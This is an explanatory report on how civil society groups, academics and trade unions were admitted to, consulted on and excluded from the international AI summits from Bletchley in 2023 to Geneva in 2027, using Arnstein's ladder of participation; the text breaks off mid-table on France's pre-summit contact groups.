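# Civil society, academics and trade unions at the international AI summits

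## What the AI summits are and what taking part can mean

The international AI summits are meetings where governments discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. Technology companies, researchers and other outside organisations also attend. The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea (jointly with the UK), France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027. Each summit so far has produced a declaration that governments sign but that is not legally binding.

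Academics and civil society groups have also sought a place at these meetings. Civil society is a broad label for organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, charities, think tanks and trade unions. How much academics and these organisations could take part depended heavily on the host, because the summits have almost no rules of their own.

### The summits so far

| Summit | Dates | Host | Stated theme | Main text |
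|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) | Bletchley Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Seoul Declaration; separate safety commitments by companies |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | Innovation and investment, culture, environment, access | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
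| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | Impact; "democratising" AI | New Delhi declaration |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | None yet |

The summits' subject widened as the series went on. Before Bletchley, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) described a meeting about frontier AI for governments, leading companies, civil society groups and research experts. For Seoul, the government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* added innovation and inclusivity to safety. In a text produced at Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies on how they would handle dangerous capabilities in their models, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

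Paris was a sharper turn. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, described a move from safety to the adoption of AI, and counted 61 countries and regional blocs behind the final statement, with the United States and the United Kingdom both refusing to sign. New Delhi brought the Americans back. More than 90 countries signed there, China and the United States among them, according to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. It was also the first summit in a country of the Global Majority, a term for Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, where most people live. (South Korea is in Asia, of course, but people who use the term usually leave out its richest economies.)

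The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities for the summit: AI as a driver of prosperity, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The federal department for environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations, and Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, coordinates them as the government's delegate. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but the Swiss government's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) bars them from influencing the official agenda or the political outcomes.

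The United Arab Emirates plans to host the 2028 summit and co-chair the Geneva summit the year before, according to *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), a report by its state news agency carried by Sharjah 24. ThePrint's *Switzerland to host next edition of AI summit* (2026) quotes the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, calling the UAE the incoming host for 2028 and a "partner" for Geneva, a softer word than co-chair. Hickok and colleagues still treated the Emirati plan as unconfirmed in March 2026. In May, Swiss officials told a workshop that the UAE and Japan had both expressed interest in hosting, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), and when Switzerland presented the summit in August, it named no co-chair. A summit in the UAE in 2028 looks likely, but no body exists that could confirm it.

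### No treaty, no secretariat

The summit series has no founding treaty, no secretariat and no standing rules on membership, hosting or how to write a declaration. By contrast, a General Assembly resolution fixed the first two meetings of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in May 2027. The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* points to that resolution and calls for similar clarity about the future hosts and agendas of the "informal, state-led" summits.

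In practice, a government volunteers to host and the current host and the other participants go along with it, as Switzerland's case shows. In January 2026 the Swiss government's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) announced that the country was willing. By then officials had finished their preparations in close contact with India and secured the money, but they left the final decision to the meeting in Delhi. Three weeks later, in Delhi, Parmelin announced that Geneva would host the 2027 summit. The series could also stop. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were thinking of asking for the summits to end.

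*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) notes that the host has typically decided who takes part. This applies to governments too, and only some of the 28 participants that signed at Bletchley joined the leaders' session on the second day. The consequences are larger for outside groups. The gaps between summits have run from six to sixteen months, and each time these groups have had to find out which ministry was in charge, whether it would consult anyone, and how. Hickok and colleagues describe civil society as stuck in a cycle of reacting to each new host. That is a fair complaint, but the lack of rules also meant that India could open its summit to the general public without anyone's permission, though Switzerland is not obliged to do the same.

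This may change. According to the Global Network Initiative, Swiss officials are considering how to make the series more permanent without duplicating the UN's work.

### Who the outsiders are

"Civil society" and "academia" cover at least six kinds of participant that want different things, though hosts tend to list each as if it were a single group.

Rights groups want governments to treat international human rights law as the framework for AI policy. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, academics and rights and press-freedom organisations, held an online workshop about the Geneva summit in May 2026 with a research centre at National Law University Delhi and the Swiss communications office. More than 65 people joined, in five regional groups. The organisers report that human rights came up first, and in every region. Participants also asked for travel money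 and help with visas, a formal part in setting the agenda, and a public register of commitments with a named owner and a deadline for each. Some concerns differed by region. African participants objected to the extraction of data from communities without consent, while Latin American participants wanted companies to check their own operations for human rights abuses. The organisers wrote the summary and also campaign for this kind of participation, so participants may have agreed slightly less than it suggests.

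AI-ethics researchers overlap with the rights groups but focus more on who holds power over the technology. They study the harm AI already does through discrimination, surveillance or worse working conditions. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) argue that companies have taken control of what words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation" mean, and that nobody challenges them when critics are absent. For the Geneva summit, they want civil society to help design the agenda. They also want better dates, since the Delhi summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

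A third group worries about catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from AI, for example through weapons or loss of human control. These organisations want summits to concentrate on the most capable models and to end in firm limits on them. According to CSIS, many were enthusiastic after Bletchley and extremely disappointed after Paris. The Future of Life Institute, one of the best known, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it found the text vague and unambitious. Paris had the longer guest list, which suggests that a more open summit does not necessarily produce a better result for a particular group.

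Trade unions speak for workers on jobs, pay and conditions, and they want workers to have a say before an employer introduces AI. Unlike most of the other groups, unions have members who elect their leaders, which gives them a stronger claim to represent people.

The part universities play is harder to define, because academics take part in several roles. Some are scientific advisers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the international report on AI safety, which appeared in draft at Seoul, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes, and in full just before Paris. Some organise their own events. C4DT, a centre at the Swiss technical university EPFL, announced a conference called *AI Sovereignty* for November 2026, with official approval as part of the run-up to Geneva. Academics generally want evidence to be heard, and often want research partnerships too. They may also get access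 that campaigners do not. When the Swiss government first announced the Geneva summit, in *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026), it named academia and the private sector as the partners it meant to work with closely, and mentioned civil society only among those who would gain momentum from the event.

Finally, foundations take part mostly as funders. They pay for other groups' research, travel and events, and can use a summit to launch joint projects with governments.

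### Arnstein's ladder and the five degrees

All of these groups can truthfully say that they "took part" in a summit, but that can mean anything from attending as a visitor to helping shape the text. American city planners faced the same ambiguity in the 1960s, when federal programmes against poverty and urban decay began to require residents to participate. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in one of these programmes, Model Cities. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) sorted what she had seen into eight rungs, solely by how much power citizens had over the end product.

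The two lowest rungs are manipulation and therapy, where officials set up committees to win residents' support or to correct their attitudes. Arnstein did not count these as participation. She called the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens hold some of that right only on the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

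Two of her cases show the difference between involving residents and giving them some power. In New Haven, officials called a large meeting about a grant proposal they had already written and asked for a show of hands on each part. One observer compared asking who favoured a health clinic to asking who favours motherhood. In Philadelphia, the city asked community leaders to endorse an application of more than 400 pages. They refused, won a couple of weeks to review it, and rewrote the section on citizen participation, which the city sent to Washington word for word. The residents' organisation ended up with five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, and no plan could go to the city council until the two sides had negotiated their differences. Both cities could say that they had involved residents, but those in Philadelphia saw the document while it could still change and were able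 to withhold their agreement.

Later scales of participation descend from this ladder. For the AI summits five degrees are enough:

| Degree | What an outside group can do | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Being admitted | Enter the official meetings, the sessions that the host government runs for leaders or ministers | Informing |
| Speaking | Put its views to governments, aloud or in writing | Consultation |
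| Shaping the agenda | Get a subject onto the list of what governments will discuss | Placation |
| Drafting | See the draft declaration and negotiate its wording | Partnership |
| Deciding | Approve or block the final text | Delegated power or citizen control |

The match is rough. A group that sees a draft but gets no answer to its comments is nearer to placation, whatever the host calls the exercise. Arnstein thought that real life might need 150 rungs, and she warned that neither the powerful nor the powerless is a single bloc. That warning applies to summits, where a rights group and a group focused on catastrophic risk may compete for ministers' time.

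The residents Arnstein wrote about lived in the neighbourhoods under discussion. But the organisations at a summit mostly choose themselves or wait for a host to choose them, and few answer to the people they speak for. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that only government representatives sign the declarations, so none of these organisations can reach the highest degree of participation in the declarations. Companies came closer at Seoul, where they signed commitments of their own.

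### A speaker who never sees the draft

A researcher from a digital rights group might accept a host's invitation to join a panel on AI and policing. She would have a badge and speak for ten minutes to a full room that includes a few government advisers. But the negotiators would have finished the declaration the week before, and she would first read it when the host put it online.

She is at the second degree, which is speaking. This is true even if she proposed the panel herself, because the panel programme is separate from the ministers' agenda, and she added something only to the programme. Arnstein would call this consultation, where people can give their opinion but have no assurance that anyone will take it into account.

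Suppose one of the advisers takes notes, the negotiators reopen the text, and a sentence on policing appears in the declaration. The researcher has had influence, perhaps a lot of it, but she has not moved up a degree. Nobody had to listen to her, and she will not hear about it if another government deletes the sentence the next morning. If the host had sent her group the draft three weeks ahead and negotiated over its comments, that would count as drafting, even if she never went to the venue. The degrees measure a group's formal position, but a group can also have influence through other routes, such as a scientific report, a newspaper campaign or an old friend in the ministry.

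Hickok and colleagues think the researcher's position is typical. They call it a "participation paradox", in which civil society is invited to speak more and more often but remains largely shut out of setting the agenda and making decisions. The four work for the Global Network Initiative and its partner centre in Delhi, which ran their own event around the Indian summit, so they know the process first-hand and have a stake in changing it.

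### Outcomes or appearances

Attendance at the AI summits rose from about a hundred people at Bletchley to a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi. Did wider participation change what governments and companies agreed, or only how the summits looked? Long before the first AI summit, Arnstein argued that participation without a transfer of power lets officials claim they considered all sides while only some sides benefit. Alanoca and Okolo suspect much the same of New Delhi, where they see "optics of inclusion" covering a more selective reality.

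The number of participants doesn't show whether they influenced the outcome. When a declaration includes something a group asked for, the group may have caused the change, or the host may have wanted it anyway. India, for example, had its own reasons to call for wider access to AI, so a passage about access is weak evidence that civil society put it there. Better evidence would be an early draft without the passage, a dated proposal for it from an outside group, and a later draft that includes it, but governments seldom publish their drafts. Apparent failure is also hard to judge, since a group that persuades negotiators to drop a bad sentence leaves no trace in the final text. And because the declarations are voluntary and nobody formally tracks whether governments keep to them, a change of wording may have no effect on what anyone does.

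## Who was admitted to the official meetings, and who objected

Admission is the lowest of the five degrees of participation and the easiest to check. Official lists of the organisations that took part exist for the first two summits. The counts below come from two UK government sources, the list for Bletchley and *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

| Category | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
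| Governments | 27, plus the UK as host | 20, including both hosts |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 |
| Total on the list | 120 | 50 |

No trade union appears on either list. Both lists name organisations rather than people. In November 2023 a member of parliament asked for the Bletchley invitation and attendance lists, and the UK government referred the MP to the list of organisations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who turned down an invitation or how many people each organisation sent.

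### Bletchley: a small venue and a narrow subject

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June 2023. Five days later, a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would include civil society, academics and people already harmed by algorithms. Viscount Camrose, the minister who answered, said that officials were still exploring how to represent such groups, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a page on a website that republishes UK parliamentary records. He was more definite about including governments, leading technology companies and researchers.

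Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped to plan the summit, wrote on X that it would be small because Bletchley Park has limited space and the government wanted a tightly focused meeting. About 100 guests would attend, split roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. Many start-ups and investors had hoped to come, according to *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, a report by the British technology news site UKTN. But Clifford said that business places would go only to companies "building the most powerful models". He said the aim was to scrutinise the companies whose systems might be dangerous, and denied that it was to shut others out.

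The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also limited the guests to a small number of countries, academics, civil society representatives and companies that had "already done thinking in this area".

Both arguments have some merit. A discussion is possible among a hundred people but not ten thousand, and a first meeting on an unfamiliar subject benefits from people who know it. But the host alone decided who had the relevant expertise, and it had defined "this area" as frontier AI, a subject that few unions or rights groups had studied under that name.

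In the end the host also admitted industry organisations that were not building the most powerful models. The list of 40 includes Sony, the software firm Salesforce, the German defence company Helsing and the trade association techUK. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 and found that half of the 40 were headquartered in the United States.

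The 46 academic and civil society bodies that the government invited came from both sides of the debate over AI risk. The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute work mainly on harm that AI already does. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center work mainly on catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the work on catastrophic risk, also attended.

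The figure of 46 overstates civil society's presence, however. About half of the entries are universities, academies or research institutes, and Oxford appears three times under different names. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a British state funding body, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights is an intergovernmental body, and Cohere for AI was the research arm of a company that was also on the industry list. Conversely, the industry list includes EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Only six of the 46 are based outside Europe and North America.

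Before the summit, the government defended its decision not to invite unions. Frances O'Grady, a Labour peer who had led the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union federation, until the end of 2022, asked whether ministers planned to invite the TUC. Camrose replied on 26 October that the summit was "not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He thanked the unions for their analysis and promised to keep talking to them after the summit.

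That answer fits the summit's title, but the programme was broader. According to the UK government's published outline, one roundtable on the first day covered the effects of frontier AI on society, including elections, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. That roundtable could have covered jobs without any change to the agenda.

### The second day at Bletchley

The first day consisted mostly of roundtables that mixed ministers, companies, academics and campaigners. On the second, according to the programme, the prime minister would meet only "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while the technology secretary met other ministers. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes two sessions for Sunak's group. One was for a few governments and international bodies, including the United States, the European Union and the United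 Nations, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. The other brought in the leading AI companies.

An article in Byline Times (2023), published nine days before the summit, complained of secrecy about the guests and concluded that, as far as anyone could tell, civil society would have no place on the second day. This was partly wrong. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that "representatives from civil society" met world leaders and AI developers on 2 November, the second day. The phrase doesn't indicate how many attended, and it comes from the host, but their presence matters for the comparison with later summits.

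### Two letters in three days

On Monday 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individual experts published an open letter to Sunak. Three groups coordinated it: the TUC, the Open Rights Group (which campaigns for digital rights) and Connected by Data (which wants communities to have a say over data and AI). Adam Cantwell-Corn set out Connected by Data's case in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

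The signatories complained that the summit was a "closed door event" that had marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most, and that it focused too much on remote dangers and too little on present harms, such as workers being fired by algorithm. They asked for a wide range of expertise at the summit and in the work after it, and for the people most exposed to harm to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table". Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people to shape AI.

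Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Article 19 and Access Now signed the letter, and none of them was on the official guest list. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also lists British unions such as Unite, Unison, Prospect and the National Union of Journalists as signatories, along with the International Trade Union Confederation, whose affiliates have 191 million members. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed the letter even though they were on the guest list, which suggests that some of those invited agreed that the range of guests was too narrow.

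The letter came out two days before the summit, too late to have much chance of changing the invitations, so news coverage was a more realistic target. The organisers' log, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), lists 49 items for the week from 30 October, from outlets including the Financial Times, the BBC, Bloomberg and the news agencies AP and AFP. That total overstates how widely the letter was covered, because it includes several pieces from the same newspapers, separate outlets that appear to have run the same agency story, and a Scientific American article that seems to be about a different letter. Even so, a reader following the summit in the British press that week would probably have come across the complaint.

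On 1 November, the summit's first day, a group of civil society participants in the summit published a separate joint statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* attributed it to 11 organisations, but the published text has 12 signatories, made up of seven organisations and five individuals who gave their affiliations. The individuals included Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, and Chinasa Okolo, then at the Brookings Institution, who later co-wrote the criticism of the Delhi summit with Alanoca.

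The signatories' demands were more specific than those of the open letter. They wanted governments to enforce the laws that already apply to AI, require independent testing by law, and give regulators the power to punish companies. They also wanted research meant to guide policy to be free of industry influence. They wrote that their own views were those of a limited few, because the government had invited only "a small subset" of the groups working on AI. They asked for more people from outside the Global North to be included.

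The statement has some weight because its signatories were on the guest list themselves and had nothing to gain by criticising it. They also came from more than one camp. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, signed alongside the Algorithmic Justice League. But the signatories, all based in Britain or the United States, represented only about a quarter of the academic and civil society bodies at the summit.

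The host recorded in the chair's summary that participants on both days wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. Groups that were not admitted could not have got their views into the summary in the same way, so admission had some value, even though the summary was not binding.

### The government's defence

In the House of Commons on 9 November, Kevin Brennan, a Labour member, asked Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, why she had left the creative industries off the guest list and offered them "the sop of a side roundtable". Donelan answered that the summit had lasted only two days and had a strategic focus, so "not everybody could be engaged and attend". She pointed to the earlier "road to the summit" events, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* puts at 24.

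Scottish members complained that the government had excluded the devolved administrations too. Donelan replied that AI is not a devolved matter and that the UK government had represented the people of Scotland (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

Donelan's explanation accounts for the summit's size but not for who was invited. There were 120 places for governments and organisations, and one for the TUC would not have made the meeting unmanageable. Camrose gave a better defence, that the subject was frontier AI and not work. That principle is at least consistent, but a host that chooses the subject can use it to exclude almost anyone.

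### Seoul: nine organisations

South Korea and the UK ran a much smaller meeting six months later, and the leaders held their session by video. The number of companies and industry bodies fell from 40 at Bletchley to 18 at Seoul, while the number from academia and civil society fell from 46 to nine, so industry outnumbered them by two to one. Favouring companies made some sense, since one aim at Seoul was to get them to sign safety commitments.

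Six of the nine had also been at Bletchley: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Future of Life Institute, the Canadian research institute Mila, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The newcomers were two Korean universities and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that tests AI models for bias and other faults. Both camps were still represented, but by fewer organisations.

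Of those who had signed the insiders' statement at Bletchley, only the Ada Lovelace Institute was on the Seoul list. The Royal Society, Oxford and the Center for AI Safety, which had not signed, were also no longer on the list, so the other signatories' absence was not necessarily punishment.

Korean groups had a better case. On 20 May 2024, the day before the summit, six of them published a joint statement in Korean and English, Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The six included Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers; Jinbonet, a digital rights group; and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a large watchdog organisation. They welcomed the summit in principle but objected that its official website did not properly disclose how it would run or which outside groups would take part, and that organisations critical of the Korean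 government's AI policies had not received invitations.

A version of the participant list dated three weeks after the summit partly supports the second objection. It includes four Korean companies (LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom) and two Korean universities, but no Korean campaigning groups. It is unclear whether groups were left out because of their criticism, since the hosts do not seem to have admitted friendly Korean groups either.

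The hosts and their critics also meant different things by "inclusion", one of the summit's themes. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, had said it meant sharing the benefits of AI, narrowing gaps between countries, and respecting different cultures and languages. These aims concern who benefits from AI, and a government can pursue them without inviting anyone. The six groups wanted poorer countries and marginalised people to help govern AI as well as benefit from it. They also wanted countries to discuss international rules in an open forum rather than in "an elite club of a few developed countries".

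### Paris: a wider first day and a closed second one

The French organisers said several times that they wanted the February 2025 summit to be "as inclusive as possible", and they admitted far more people than the British or the Koreans had. Alanoca and Okolo put the number of participants at over 1,000. But the larger attendance was mainly at the first of the summit's two parts.

On 10 February, the first day of the Paris summit, companies, researchers and civil society groups could attend sessions but had little contact with the governments they had come to influence. Governments met behind closed doors on the second day, and only they contributed to the final statement. This account comes from *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), which Konstantinos Komaitis wrote for DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Komaitis also reports that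 civil society organisations found it extremely difficult to get a ticket. The article is an opinion piece, and its conclusion that such summits are not designed to produce anything of value goes too far. But Hickok and colleagues also describe entry to the main summit as restricted.

This time the objection came five days before the opening, when Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank on digital policy, published *Global AI governance* (2025), a call signed by more than 40 experts. It noted that some civil society groups would be invited, but that nobody yet knew which ones or what they would be able to do there. The signatories included AlgorithmWatch, Wikimedia France, the Nigerian digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, and a co-founder of PauseIA, a French group that campaigns about catastrophic risk.

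They made three requests:

- Organisers should publish how they select civil society participants, and should look beyond the best-established organisations.
- Institutions that ask for contributions should have a duty to respond and to explain what they did with them.
- Public bodies should set up funds so that small organisations can afford to take part.

These requests are narrower and more useful than the open letter of 2023. An "equal seat at the table" is hard to define, let alone to grant, whereas a host can quickly publish its selection criteria. The second request also goes beyond admission, because outside groups would receive an answer, which they don't get from ordinary consultation.

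A longer report behind the call, Renaissance Numérique's *AI Governance* (2025), draws on three discussions with more than 60 experts during 2024. It ranks different kinds of AI governance by how open they are to civil society. It rates events as usually open, but names the past international AI summits as exceptions. The report also describes how civil society's influence changes over the life of a decision. Civil society has many ways to affect the agenda, by holding events or mobilising the press, but few when an institution approves its text. It has more options again afterwards, when it can publish reviews of the results. The Paris summit broadly followed this pattern, closing its doors when governments approved the text.

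The same report acknowledges that organisers have to pick out useful contributions from thousands of offers and judge whether the organisations that apply are really representative. It says few institutions explain how they do this, and that this is part of why selection looks arbitrary.

### Delhi: open gates and a closed day

India was the first host to open its summit to the general public. Over 250,000 people had registered by the opening day, 16 February 2026, according to The Independent's *India’s flagship AI summit descends into chaos amid long queues*. The venue was Bharat Mandapam, a 123-acre exhibition complex. Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins* describes an "all-purpose trade show", with halls of medical and agricultural products. Civil society groups could also apply to hold sessions in the official programme.

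Admission to the Delhi summit could be withdrawn at any moment. Around midday on the first day, security staff cleared exhibitors out of the venue without warning because the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was about to visit. Fortune's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the entry policy kept changing and describes complaints of a "VIP culture" that made ordinary visitors feel like third-class citizens. One woman spent three hours in traffic and two more in a queue. On the third day the organisers restricted access again because of Modi and visiting dignitaries, but also extended the exhibition's opening hours, according to The Hans India's *India AI Summit 2026 Day 3* (2026).

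The most serious restriction came on Thursday 19 February, the fourth day, when Modi gave his speech. Heads of state and senior executives attended, but Hickok and colleagues report that civil society could not. Nelson, who had signed the insiders' statement at Bletchley, was also in Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo write that she praised the organisers for dropping the invitation-only rule but found it paradoxical that they kept civil society out of the main discussions on the day the technology chiefs were there.

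Security explains part of this, since no government would admit a quarter of a million registered visitors to a building where presidents were meeting. But the executives were also private citizens, and the organisers evidently found a way to check them, so they could have done the same for 20 people from rights groups, unions and universities. Bletchley was far more exclusive, yet at least a few people from civil society were in the room with the leaders on the second day.

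After the chaotic opening day, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, apologised on the Tuesday to anyone who had faced problems and called the turnout "phenomenal", according to Voice&Data's *Vaishnaw apologises for Day 1 chaos at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). His apology was for queues and disruption. It could not have covered the exclusion on the leaders' day, which came two days later.

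### What the attendance figures count

Accounts of the summit series often compare 100 people at Bletchley with 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in Delhi, although these numbers measure different things. Alanoca and Okolo also present the numbers together, but go on to ask what such metrics mean.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | Guests the UK planned to have at Bletchley | UKTN |
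| 120 | Guest governments and organisations at Bletchley | UK government |
| About 150 | People who took part at Bletchley over two days | UK government |
| Over 1,000 | Participants in Paris in total | Alanoca and Okolo |
| More than 70,000 | People who had attended in Delhi by the second day | Voice&Data |
| Over 250,000 | People who had registered for Delhi by the opening day | The Independent |
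| 600,000 | Participants recorded in Delhi in total | Alanoca and Okolo |

The figure of 100 for Bletchley was the planned attendance. If each of the 120 governments and organisations on the list sent at least one person, at least 120 people attended, so the official count of about 150 is more plausible. Nearly all of those people were in, or next to, the official meetings.

The Paris figure combines attendance on the broad first day with the much smaller number of people who had access to the leaders. In Delhi, most of the 600,000 presumably came for the exhibition and the public sessions, and it is unclear whether they were 600,000 different people. The total is more than double the number who had registered by the opening day. It averages 120,000 a day over five days, compared with the 70,000 the minister claimed near the start. Late registration could explain the gap, as could counting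 entries instead of people, which would count a student who came every day five times.

A better comparison would count the people from outside government and industry at each summit's meeting of leaders or ministers, but no such series of figures exists. The accounts support only a rough description: an unspecified few attended at Bletchley, access was restricted in Paris, and none were present on the leaders' day in Delhi. By that measure, the summits became no more open between 2023 and 2026, and may have become less so, while total attendance grew several thousandfold.

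### Dates, money, notice and visas

The Delhi summit clashed with Lunar New Year and Ramadan, which made it harder for invited people from China and much of East and South-East Asia, and for invited Muslims, to attend. This was despite the hosts' promise to bring in countries that earlier summits had neglected. Nelson raised the scheduling problem in Delhi, on a panel that the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. According to Alanoca and Okolo, it was the summit's only all-women panel.

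Money is a more permanent obstacle. A large company can send a delegation to every summit from its travel budget, while a rights group with four employees has to find a funder or stay at home. Preparing properly for a summit also takes a small organisation's staff away from other work. According to Renaissance Numérique's report, official consultations can run to dozens of pages of precise questions that take legal and technical knowledge to answer, and dozens of similar initiatives may be under way at once.

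Late notice makes all of this worse, and groups have complained about it at nearly every summit. UKTN (2023) reported that little more than a week before Bletchley there was still no official list of participants. The Korean and French groups made the same complaint in the last days before Seoul and Paris. Hickok and colleagues blame the lack of a standard procedure, which leaves outside groups to act at the last minute.

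Last-minute confirmation of a place comes too late for most people who still need a visa. France and Switzerland both belong to the Schengen area, where consulates normally have 15 days to decide on an application and can take up to 45. A researcher from Lagos or Dhaka who learned five days before the Paris summit that she had a place would have had almost no chance of attending unless she already held a visa, while a colleague from Berlin would not have needed one.

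The same rules will apply in Geneva, which is also one of the most expensive cities in the world. Hickok and colleagues warn that fewer academics and campaigners from the Global Majority may come than came to Delhi, unless somebody makes a deliberate effort to bring them. Alanoca and Okolo want support for those who need it most. The Swiss have made planning easier by fixing the June dates well in advance, and the dates clash with neither Lunar New Year nor Ramadan. But visa applicants will usually need a letter of invitation, which the organisers would have to send by early May to allow for the full 45 days.

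## Roundtables, steering committees and working groups before the summits

Outside groups that could not get into a summit, or could not afford to travel to it, might still reach the officials preparing it. Meeting those officials early can be more useful than attending the summit, because governments settle much of a declaration before their leaders arrive. Britain relied on one-off events, while France relied on groups that met for months. India set up working groups of governments, with several separate channels for everyone else.

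### Britain: 24 events and an anonymous summary

The UK government ran its programme with six partners: the Royal Society and the British Academy (the national academies for the sciences and the humanities), the Alan Turing Institute (which researches AI), the trade association techUK, the entrepreneurs' network Founders Forum, and the British Standards Institution. None of the six is a union or a rights group. Officials also held roundtables with chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. According to the government's own summary, ministers attended most of the 24 events, and hundreds of people and organisations took part.

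The government picked the partners but did not explain who chose the guests. Members of the public had little chance to take part. A member of the House of Lords wrote in a City AM column that week, *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement*, that the only open parts of the summit programme were questions and answers on X and LinkedIn.

Officials invited these views after publishing the summit's five objectives, so participants could comment on the agenda but had little chance to set it. Participants broadly accepted the government's list of frontier risks, but they also raised discrimination, disinformation, financial crime and autonomous weapons. They were concerned about jobs too, which ministers had refused to invite the unions to discuss. Some participants wanted Britain to back open-source AI, and others feared that complicated rules would favour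 the largest companies over start-ups.

It is impossible to tell how many people held each of these views. The government warned that an item in the summary might reflect the opinion of many participants or "valuable insight from at least one participant". It did not seek a consensus, ask anyone for evidence or attribute any view to a named person or organisation. Without attribution, neither a rights group that attended three events nor a company could show that it had been heard.

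One passage in the summary calls for a single assessment of the worldwide evidence on AI risk and says Britain would be well placed to lead it. This resembles the international report that Yoshua Bengio later chaired. The passage is written in the government's voice, so it is unclear whether the idea came from a guest or from the official who wrote the summary.

The summary is dated 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened, and by then the government had already published the programme. Nobody outside government could therefore correct the summary before ministers met. Officials may still have taken account of what they heard, since they had attended the discussions weeks earlier.

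The government also listed steps it had already taken on the issues participants raised. It said its new AI Safety Institute would look at social harms such as bias and disinformation as well as extreme risks. In February 2025, just after the Paris summit, ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, and it stopped working on bias, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*.

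### France: a steering committee and five contact groups

The French organisers started much further ahead of their summit and gave outsiders seats on bodies that met repeatedly. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy, led the preparations. Under her, five more envoys each ran a "contact group" on one of the summit's themes. The groups met from the summer of 2024, more than six months before the summit, to develop its outcomes jointly, according to the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

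| Contact group | Led by | Reported participants | Work before the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | Over 200 people | Plan for a platform to share data, open models and other tools |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Almost 40 representatives of governments, employers, workers, experts and companies | Network of observatories on AI and work |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Over 150 organisations in 20 countries, for its work on sustainability | Review of what they needed for more sustainable AI |
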